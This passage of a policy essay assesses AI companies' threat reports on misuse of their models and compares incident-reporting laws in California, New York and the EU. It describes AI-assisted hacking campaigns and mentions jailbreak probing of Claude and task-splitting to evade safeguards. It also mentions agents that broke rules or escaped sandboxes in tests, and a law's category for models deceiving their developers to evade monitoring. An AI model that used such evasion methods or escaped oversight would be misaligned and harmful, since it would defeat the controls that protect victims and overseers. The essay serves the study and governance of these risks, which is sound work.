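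The same article describes researchers who doubted the report because, in their experience, AI agents could not yet carry out tasks with many steps without human input. That objection now looks weak, because by September 2026 Anthropic was describing several unconnected groups whose agents attacked multiple victims for hours or days with little supervision. The GTG-1002 claims now look quite ordinary, but the complaint that outsiders could not check them still stands.

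### What improved by September 2026

Anthropic's September report addresses Beaumont's complaint for most of its hacking cases. It lists attackers' internet addresses, their Telegram groups and the places where they stored stolen data. It also names tools, including PentAGI, a publicly available framework for running AI hacking agents, and TruffleHog, which one criminal used to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in them.

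The case of GTG-20006, the Russian espionage actor that got into hotel WiFi, is the best documented. Anthropic names seven of the actor's malicious tools and gives one operator's online handle, "JackPoterz". Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) also supports the case, as it had described the same hotel attacks on 31 July. Microsoft published twelve indicators (four domains, six internet addresses and two file fingerprints), the date each first appeared, and searches that customers could run on their own networks.

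Microsoft also explained that it classified the attackers as a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard because of technical similarities to another sub-group, the way they extracted email and their choice of victims. The American and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. A third company, ReliaQuest, had reported part of the activity on 23 July. Readers therefore don't have to trust Anthropic to believe that someone hijacked hotel WiFi to deliver malware.

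This support is weaker than it first appears. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for collaborating on the investigation, so its report is not fully independent. If the "public reporting" that Anthropic cites for its own attribution means Microsoft's report, each company may be relying partly on the other.

The two companies also use different names for the malware. Microsoft calls the main program CornFlake and says it installs itself as "Cloud Sync Service", while Anthropic lists CloudSyncSvc. These are probably the same program, but readers would need more than similar names to be sure, such as a file fingerprint published by both companies.

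Microsoft's report also does little to confirm what Claude did. It says the attackers used AI for a significant portion of their operations, but not which model they used or how much of the work the model did. It also says the tidy style and full comments in one program suggest AI may have helped write it. The hotel attacks are therefore well corroborated, but Anthropic is still the only source for Claude's share in them.

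The September report partly answers Easterly. Anthropic describes a range, from actors who used Claude as a programming assistant to agents that worked unattended, rather than giving one percentage. The report says that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. It also says that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations that a human directed at every step, which a company would not write if it only wanted to advertise its model's abilities.

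Some of the figures are useful too. For example, a lone hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. But Anthropic gives no count to support its claim that AI agents did "nearly all of the work" in stealing more than 2,100 sets of access tokens. It also says very little about how often Claude made mistakes, although it was frank about this in November.

The indicators also have gaps. Anthropic gives none for GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to look for flaws in security products. The group found several previously unknown flaws in "a major security product", which Anthropic does not name. Withholding the name is reasonable, because naming a product before its maker has fixed the flaws would help other attackers, but Anthropic could have said whether it had told the maker. The September report mentions GTG-1002 only in passing, apparently under the new label GTG-10002,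 and adds no indicators for it.

### How intelligence agencies grade sources and express doubt

Phrases such as "high confidence" and "likely" come from intelligence work, where their use is supposed to follow rules. The National Intelligence University traces the American rules to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence estimate on weapons of mass destruction, after which Congress required agencies to have their analysis evaluated. The rules are now in ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which leads the US intelligence community.

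ICD 203 sets nine standards for analysts, five of which apply directly to threat reports. These five require analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain uncertainty, keep evidence separate from judgement, consider other explanations, and say when a judgement has changed. The directive also assigns probability ranges to certain terms. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" means 80 to 95%, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99%.

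Confidence in a judgement depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it, and is separate from the likelihood of the event. An analyst who knew only a hacker's working hours might think it likely that the hacker was in China, but with low confidence, because someone elsewhere could work the same hours. ODNI tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers tend to confuse the two. The National Intelligence University says that the directive failed to define levels of confidence, so different agencies used them inconsistently.

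No law requires AI companies to follow ICD 203, but the directive is a fair standard for judging their wording. Anthropic's summary page on GTG-1002 expresses "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The full report, where readers would expect more care, states the attribution as fact. It also says the speed of the attack "proves" the model was working autonomously, which mixes evidence with judgement. The public learned the grounds for the attribution through a journalist.

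Anthropic also did not address other explanations worth considering. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use a closely watched American model when they could use private ones of their own. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. Anthropic may have had a good answer, but it did not give readers one.

Caveats can also be lost when others repeat a company's claims. At a hearing of the US House of Representatives on 17 December 2025, Representative Josh Brecheen said the attack showed that complex campaigns were possible "with little to no human interaction". Klein had said a month earlier that people built the system and checked its work. On a smaller scale, CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) introduced the GTG-10007 case as two undergraduates running the whole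 operation, though Anthropic had written that two of the operators were undergraduates. Companies can't control how others repeat their claims, but they can put the caveat in the same sentence as the claim.

NATO and the Five Eyes countries use a simpler method called the Admiralty system. Analysts give each source a letter for reliability, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and each piece of information a number for credibility, from 1 (confirmed by independent sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean there is no basis for judging. Analysts grade the two separately so that they don't accept a strange claim just because its source is good or reject a true one just because its source is bad.

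Anthropic probably deserves a B for its account of what its own logs show. It has a reason to make its models sound powerful. In 2024, its then security chief publicised a case in which a Claude model had supposedly found a security flaw. According to The Stack, the researcher Sean Heelan showed that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix. But Anthropic corrected the error about request speed within a day.

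The claims themselves need different ratings. The hotel WiFi attacks come close to a 1. The basic story of GTG-1002 is about a 2 ("probably true"), because it is unconfirmed but makes sense and fits what others have seen. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, one expert said that some details "ring true", including the need to correct the AI's hallucinated findings. The figure of 80 to 90% gets a 6. In much of the November 2025 argument over the report, people were rating different claims without realizing it.

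### Measuring threat data

Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) also tried to measure the quality of indicators directly in *Reading the Tea Leaves*. They studied 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and 8 feeds of malware fingerprints, some free and some paid. They defined six measures, which a small invented example can illustrate.

Suppose an AI company publishes 10 indicators from an attack. A security firm publishes 20 from the same attack, and 4 of them are also on the AI company's list. A government agency publishes 5, of which 2 are on the AI company's list, and 1 of those 2 is also on the security firm's list. So 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 of the AI company's indicators are on at least one other list. The company published these 0, 0, 6, 10 and 30 days after they first appeared on any list. One of its 10 indicators is wrong because it is an address that thousands of innocent websites share. Investigators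 later learn that the attack left 45 indicators in all, including the company's 9 correct ones.

| Measure | What it means | AI company's result |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Number of indicators | 10 |
| Differential contribution | Share missing from one other list (here the security firm's) | 6/10 = 60% |
| Exclusive contribution | Share that appears on no other list | 5/10 = 50% |
| Latency | Delay behind the first list to include a shared indicator | Median of 6 days |
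| Accuracy | Share that belongs on the list | 9/10 = 90% |
| Coverage | Share of everything that should be on the list | 9/45 = 20% |

Nobody normally has the full list of 45, so researchers can only set limits on the last two measures. To test accuracy, Li and colleagues looked for addresses that clearly didn't belong. They found that 33 of the 47 address feeds contained at least one address that was unreachable over the internet at the time. Twelve feeds included addresses reserved for purposes such as private networks and testing, which a basic automatic check would have caught.

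They also found very little overlap between feeds. In four of the six threat categories they studied, more than 97% of the addresses appeared in only one feed. *A different cup of TI* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2020) compared two paid services and also found few indicators in common, which appeared in the second service about a month later on average. Each source covers only a small part of what attackers do, so it is normal for an indicator to be published by only one company, and this is no reason to suspect the company.

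Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid services, and their answers partly count against judging a report by its indicators. Small volume and poor coverage bothered these customers less than earlier research had assumed. They cared more about saving their analysts' time. They may therefore find a clear account of how an attacker works, with a dozen well-explained indicators, more useful than a list of ten thousand addresses.

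### Which measures suit AI misuse

Latency is a useful measure for AI threat reports because old indicators are often useless. Microsoft's dated list makes a simple version easy to calculate. Its twelve indicators were between 8 and 154 days old at publication, with a median of about three and a half weeks. These figures measure each indicator's age rather than its delay behind another list, but age matters just as much to a defender. Anthropic took about two months to publish its account of GTG-1002, and its September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted as far back as December 2025. A company may have shared the indicators privately much earlier, so a fair measurement would need the dates of both private sharing and publication.

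The evidence must also be accurate, which is a particular problem for AI companies. The IP addresses they see are often the ones from which an attacker connected to the model, and these may belong to a VPN or a rented cloud server. One of the criminals in the September report ran ten such servers on Amazon's cloud. When the attacker stops paying, the next customer may get the address, and a defender who blocks it will then block someone innocent. Giving each address an expiry date would help defenders avoid this.

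Overlap is useful as long as readers don't treat it as a score. A high exclusive contribution may mean that the company found something nobody else could see, or that nobody can confirm what it found. AI companies will often have high figures because they can see activity on their own services that others can't. Readers who want corroboration learn more from a few indicators that an unconnected company also found than from a high or low percentage.

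Volume is a poor measure for these reports. A company could raise it by listing every address an attacker used, and a fake dating network or a propaganda office may leave few technical traces even if it does a lot of harm. Defenders also differ in what they need. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) proposes scoring indicators partly by relevance, giving more weight to the types of threat that matter most to the recipient. Coverage is an even worse measure, because it requires an estimate of all the misuse a company should have found, and nobody outside the company has one.

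None of the six measures applies to the evidence particular to AI companies, users' conversations with the model. A hotel or a bank cannot search its network records for a prompt, but other AI companies can make some use of one, because an attacker banned by one company may take the same instructions and cover story to a competitor. Anthropic published a list of the "skills", or reusable sets of instructions, that attackers had written for their agents. Other developers could use these as indicators, much as network defenders use file fingerprints.

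Claims about the AI's share of the work need a different kind of support. Companies have good reasons not to publish whole conversations, which may contain victims' data or a working attack. They could still publish short redacted extracts, including some that show failures, and explain how they calculated that share. For GTG-1002, Anthropic could have given the number of tasks, the number that a person started, corrected or approved, and the number in which Claude's output was false. Outsiders would need to see the logs to confirm those numbers, but readers would at least know what the 80 to 90% was a percentage of.

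## The view that reporting needs a duty and someone to answer to

Anthropic could leave those numbers out because nobody had the right to demand them. Many lawyers, legislators and campaigners see this as the main weakness of threat reports, however good their evidence is. They want companies to have a duty to report to someone who can ask questions and impose penalties.

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gives a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. It must also be possible for the actor to face consequences, though they don't have to follow in every case. Bovens does not count publication alone as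 accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine what the actor publishes.

### Voluntary reports against Bovens's definition

In threat reports, companies mostly explain the attackers' conduct rather than their own. Readers of OpenAI's October report had no way to make the company say when it first noticed the Iranian operation, which had run for over a year, or what it did in the meantime.

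Companies have no obligation to publish threat reports, and those that don't, such as Meta and xAI, face at most a lower score on an index.

Outsiders can ask questions and sometimes get good answers, as CyberScoop did from Anthropic's Jacob Klein about GTG-1002. But Klein was free to choose which questions to answer. Outsiders can also pass judgement, but only on what the company has released.

The consequences are mainly bad publicity and perhaps lost customers. They fall almost entirely on companies that publish, since a company that keeps quiet gives critics nothing to attack.

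### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which requires these companies to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

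- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

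Misuse by customers could normally qualify only as a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which the law defines narrowly. The risk must be that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with "no meaningful human oversight"; or escape the control of its developer or user.

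The ordinary misuse described in threat reports is therefore not covered. Propaganda is not on the list. People ran the Cambodian fraud ring, so its scams would not count however much money it stole. The GTG-1002 attackers come closer to qualifying, but they approved the important steps themselves, and nobody has suggested that they caused a billion dollars in damage. A company would not even have to report someone who used a model to design a biological weapon if it banned the account before anyone was harmed, though this is probably the case a government would most want to hear about.

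When an incident does qualify, the company has 15 days from discovering it to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain the reports under California's public records law. From 2027, the Office must send the legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year.

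A "large" frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face this penalty. For the smallest companies subject to the penalty, the maximum per violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

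By Bovens's definition, SB 53 creates an obligation and a forum, though the forum is quite weak. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports and may pass them on, but the law gives it no express power to demand more information. The law also penalizes failing to report rather than whatever went wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have.

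The law may affect voluntary threat reports in two indirect ways. First, it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A threat report that exaggerated how well a company had contained a biological weapons case could break this rule, even though the company had no duty to publish the report. Second, large developers must comply with their own published safety frameworks, so if a developer's framework promised to publish misuse cases, the Attorney General could enforce that promise. This gives campaigners a good reason to ask for such a promise, but it also gives the company's lawyers a good reason to advise against it.

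### Why the definition is so narrow

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, November 2026) examined 18 incidents in which AI agents broke rules, including some in which agents reached real outside systems during tests. It concluded that nearly all of them appeared to fall outside SB 53, but left whether any particular incident qualifies to a separate legal analysis. The incidents involve agents acting on their own initiative, not customers misusing them. But SB 53 focuses more on models escaping human control than on misuse, so if it misses most of these incidents, it is unlikely to cover the contents of a threat report.

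State officials read the law similarly. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". The Office later said that SB 53 was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The exemption for tests, which some press accounts gave as the reason, applies only to the deception category. The other three categories require that someone was hurt or that a catastrophe happened.

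The legislators had both political and principled reasons for keeping the definition narrow. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, as saying he had worked hard with the governor on one "that he would sign". *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September, lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. These changes limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

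The principled reason is marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. An expert group that Newsom convened advised legislators to concentrate on it. People ran scams and spread propaganda long before chatbots, so marginal risk is a fair reason to leave most of those cases out, but a poor reason to wait until someone is hurt. A foiled attempt to build a weapon with a model's help is good evidence of marginal risk, because the person could not have got so far with a search engine.

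The narrow definition also undermines one of the law's purposes. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on carrying out laws like SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. It recommends that California ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. If almost nothing is reportable, the first annual summary could be nearly empty, and readers could not tell whether companies had nothing to report or had ignored the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

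Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". But the law's yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, not that of a critical safety incident, so changes to what companies must report would have to be made another way. Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules in September, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and on 18 November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards.

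### New York's faster deadline

New York's RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident almost word for word as California does, so it also leaves out ordinary misuse. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026, no company has to report under it yet.

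The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, give companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore can't delay its report by prolonging its investigation. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

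Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. They are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and the office will produce its first anonymised summary in 2028. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature first passed.

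The New York office looks more like Bovens's forum than its Californian counterpart does. It can make rules, large developers must pay its running costs, and it can recommend changes to any part of the act, including the definition of an incident, in its annual report. Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The European Union's wider definition

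The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" much more broadly. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to at least one death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Two articles of the act use this definition. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities. This article matters little for threat reports, and a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Article 55 already applies to the companies that publish threat reports. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report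 them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duty in Article 55 also binds companies that have not signed.

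Some user misuse is therefore reportable in Europe. If criminals used a model to attack a hospital's computers and a patient died, the company would probably have to report it once it knew of its model's part. A scam that ruined its victims might count as serious harm to property. It is less clear whether GTG-1002 would have qualified. The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks, but it can be read as covering only attacks on the company and its model, not attacks that a customer carries out on others. Most influence operations would not qualify, because it is hard to show that they led to any of the listed harms. Attempts that the company stopped in time would not qualify either.

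The AI Office is also the strongest forum of the three. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the act nor the Code requires anyone to publish the incident reports, so the public may learn no more than it does in California.

### Seven ways to compare the regimes

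*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and identifies seven dimensions on which such systems differ. The table applies these dimensions to voluntary threat reports and to the three laws.

| Dimension | Voluntary threat reports | California | New York (from 2027) | European Union |
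|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Mostly learning | Learning and accountability | Learning and accountability | Mostly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Company to the public and chosen partners | Frontier developers and the public to the Office of Emergency Services | Frontier developers and the public to the Department of Financial Services | Providers of the most powerful models to the AI Office |
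| Type of incident | Deliberate misuse | Catastrophic harm, weight theft, loss of control, deception by a model | Same as California | Serious harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure |
| How far the risk has developed | Failed attempts as well as harm | Harm, except for deception by a model | Same as California | Harm |
| Enforcement | None | Mandatory for developers, up to $1 million | Mandatory for developers, up to $3 million | Mandatory, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
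| Who knows the reporter's identity | Everyone | The state | The state | The authorities |
| What happens next | Whatever readers choose to do | Review, sharing with agencies, yearly summary | Review, sharing with agencies, yearly summary | Questions, corrective measures, possible fines |

The largest gap is that the laws require almost no reporting of what Wei and Heim call near misses, cases where the attacker failed or the company intervened early. These cases provide most of what makes threat reports useful. China's rules do require companies to report misuse by users, but to a regulator mainly interested in controlling information.

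Wei and Heim also explain why a single reporting system seldom achieves both learning and accountability. People report their mistakes more freely when they don't expect a fine, but a regulator that can never fine anyone has little power to hold a company accountable. Other industries usually run several systems side by side. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. An AI equivalent might combine an enforceable duty to report serious harm with a protected channel for reporting near misses, and leave companies free to publish threat reports as well.

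### The Tumbler Ridge account

All of these laws cover reporting an incident to the authorities after it has happened or, at the earliest, while danger is imminent. It is harder to decide when a company should refer a user who has not yet done anything.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. Later that month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Over several days, the attacker had described scenarios involving gun violence, and an automated system had flagged the conversations. About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some wanted to alert the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

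OpenAI confirmed the ban. It said its threshold for a referral at the time was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the account did not meet it because reviewers found no credible or imminent planning. It also argued that referring people too readily can distress young users and their families and invade their privacy. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

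Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, and the company set out its changes in a letter on 26 February. It would now consider a referral even if a user had not discussed a target, a method and a time. It would also set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and get better at spotting banned users who return. The attacker had returned by opening a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the attacker's name. OpenAI said it would have referred the original account under the new rules.

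The old threshold was defensible for deciding when to send armed officers to someone's door, but it made less sense for deciding whether to tell the police anything, because they may know things the company does not. Officers had already been to the attacker's home over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned. OpenAI had only the conversations. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, but it would have given the police both sets of facts.

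A lower threshold also means reporting more harmless people. In an invented example, a company flags 100,000 users a year for violent content, and 10 of them are planning an attack. A strict rule leads to 25 referrals, including 4 of the 10. A looser rule leads to 2,000 referrals, including 8 of the 10. Under the looser rule, the company reports four more people who are planning an attack, but also 1,971 more harmless people, or almost 500 for each extra attacker. Most people would accept that if a referral led to a quiet check of police records, but far fewer would if it led to a raid.

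The case also shows how little the new laws would have helped. Eight deaths are well below the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53, and conversations about violence are not among the model behaviors that its definition requires. SB 53's whistleblower rules would not have protected the employees who wanted to call the police, because those rules cover only catastrophic risk and breaches of SB 53 itself. The EU's definition could cover a death to which a chatbot contributed, but the duty to report would begin only after the death.

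Solomon's summons supplied some of what Bovens looks for, since a forum asked questions and the company had to explain itself in public. But this happened only because someone had told a newspaper about the ban. A threat report would probably not have mentioned the ban, because one disturbed teenager is not the kind of threat actor these reports describe.

### What a duty can do to the reports

The main argument against legal duties is that they can make reporting worse, because companies may treat the legal minimum as all that anyone can expect of them. There was no sign of this in the first year of SB 53. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all kept publishing threat reports in 2026, and Anthropic's became more detailed. But this is weak evidence, because SB 53 covers little of what those reports contain. A duty to report ordinary misuse might well lead a company's lawyers to question publishing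 anything more.

A duty to report can also make companies defensive. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that companies may not know all the facts within 15 days, that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error is excessive, and that companies should get 60 days to correct a mistake. The law partly addresses these objections: a company may file an amended report when it learns more, and the penalty depends on how severe the violation is. But a company that fears a lawsuit still has reason to put as little as possible in its first report, and California requires only a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

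Excessive reporting is the greater danger if the duty extends to individual users. American law already requires online services that become aware of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it through a national clearing house called the CyberTipline, which received more than 20 million reports in 2024. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed people at technology companies, at the clearing house and in law enforcement. They found that police could not keep up with the volume and struggled to tell which reports were urgent, partly because many companies left out important details.

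An AI company with a duty to refer violent users would face the same pressure. It risks a fine and bad publicity if it fails to refer someone who later kills, but usually risks nothing if it refers someone harmless, so it would be sensible for the company to refer nearly everyone. The next account like the one in the Tumbler Ridge case might then reach the police among thousands of referrals that nobody had time to read. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring each referral to include the relevant messages and the reviewer's reasons for concern. Careless referrals would then take more work to send, and police could find the serious ones more easily.

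## The view that some findings should go only to trusted partners

Supporters of limited disclosure want each finding to go to whoever can act on it, and the public version to leave out details that could do harm. They apply the same reasoning that people apply to a company's referrals of disturbed teenagers to the police, which almost nobody thinks the company should publish.

### Reasons to withhold

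Publishing details of an operation can warn the threat actor. In its September report, Anthropic describes how operators it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude, and quickly switched to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. If Anthropic had published the clues that connected the accounts in the first pool, the operators could have removed the same clues from the second. A ban also warns threat actors, but they can't tell from it how the company caught them.

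Details about safeguards help attackers who are testing them. One AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would make it reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A public list of what Anthropic blocks would have saved the lab much of that work.

Companies sometimes disclose this kind of detail. Anthropic reported that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but that its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller sessions. Attackers already knew this trick, so disclosing it probably did little harm, and the public learned about a real weakness.

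A report can also help imitators. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and run over 4,700 fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The apps behaved differently while Apple and Google were reviewing them. Anthropic gave only those two companies the details of how the apps evaded review, and published the domains, a server address and the app names. The argument for limited disclosure is most convincing in this case, because another scammer could have used the withheld details, while people worried about a dating app mostly needed its name.

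Publishing conversations as evidence can expose users and victims. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot, three Chinese AI developers, fed their own users' conversations into Claude to collect its answers. Some of this material contained the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people, and publishing it as proof would breach their privacy a second time.

Finally, publishing too early can spoil an investigation. Police usually want to find a suspect's devices, money and associates before the suspect learns of the investigation. Even a report that names nobody can alert suspects, because they may recognise themselves in it.

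These are good reasons to withhold particular details, but much weaker reasons to hide that a case exists or that the company told someone about it.

### The 2024 proposal for responsible reporting

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gave an early and detailed plan for tiered disclosure, in which different recipients get different information. The paper, written by a team from universities, research institutes and Google DeepMind, sorted what developers know into three categories.

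Only governments would receive information on development and deployment, including future training runs and how people use existing models, because much of it is commercially sensitive. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive information on risks and harms, including near misses, and on the measures developers take against them. The list of recipients does not include the general public.

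A developer would receive information only if it also contributed some, which would give companies a reason to join and prevent free-riding. Government recipients would need to be able to keep the information secure, understand it and act on it, and be independent enough to act impartially. Kolt and colleagues admit that governments would have to build much of this capacity.

They also admit that the categories overlap. For example, a threat report on how criminals used a model contains evidence of harm, which competitors would receive under the plan, but it may also reveal how customers use the product, which competitors would not receive. Someone has to separate the two in every case, normally the company.

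### What companies and governments have adopted

Companies have gone furthest in sharing with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information:

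- Flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. This can include information about threat actors and indicators.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking.

The agreement is deliberately narrow. It does not clearly cover romance scams or propaganda campaigns, which make up much of the companies' threat reports. Companies can still share information about them directly with each other.

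Recipients may also use the information only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards. A company therefore shouldn't use a competitor's warning about a dangerous capability to build a better commercial product.

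The forum had already helped notify researchers at other companies about OpenAI's threat reports and some jailbreaks that Anthropic had published. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, citing Bloomberg, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began using the forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting distillation. Competitors can cooperate against distillation fairly easily because it threatens their revenue.

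The Frontier Model Forum's main gap is that xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members, so an actor banned by a member can move to one of those companies. In February 2026, the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced plans for a trial with AI companies outside the forum.

Sharing with governments is less developed. In May the forum was still exploring how to do it. In July the White House set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services, such as hospitals and banks, share information about software vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The group does not deal with people who misuse AI models. Hersman (2026) says in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that government and industry have no established channel for sharing information about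 biological risks.

Hersman's argument also applies to information that governments hold, because they classify much of what they know about dangerous actors. As in the Tumbler Ridge case, each side may have only some of the facts. An AI company may see a scientist's questions, for example, without knowing that the scientist's institute has a weapons programme. A public report would not solve this, because the government could not reply in public.

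In its brief, the forum shares Wei and Heim's concern about penalties and argues that taking part in private sharing should not trigger a legal duty to report. This position makes sense for near misses, but for serious incidents it is too convenient for the forum's members, since a company that had warned five competitors about a catastrophe would have no good excuse for not telling the regulator.

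### The Traffic Light Protocol

A company that shares information needs to tell recipients how far they may pass it on. The security industry uses the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) for this, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The current version has four colours and a stricter form of amber. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Label | Who may see the information | What an AI company might label this way |
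|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | A suspect's name in an open investigation |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | How an attacker got past a safeguard |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | Internet addresses that a security firm's customers should block |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A description of a new type of attack |
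| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A published threat report |

The company that supplies the information chooses its label. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* requires recipients to get the company's explicit permission before sharing the information more widely than the label allows.

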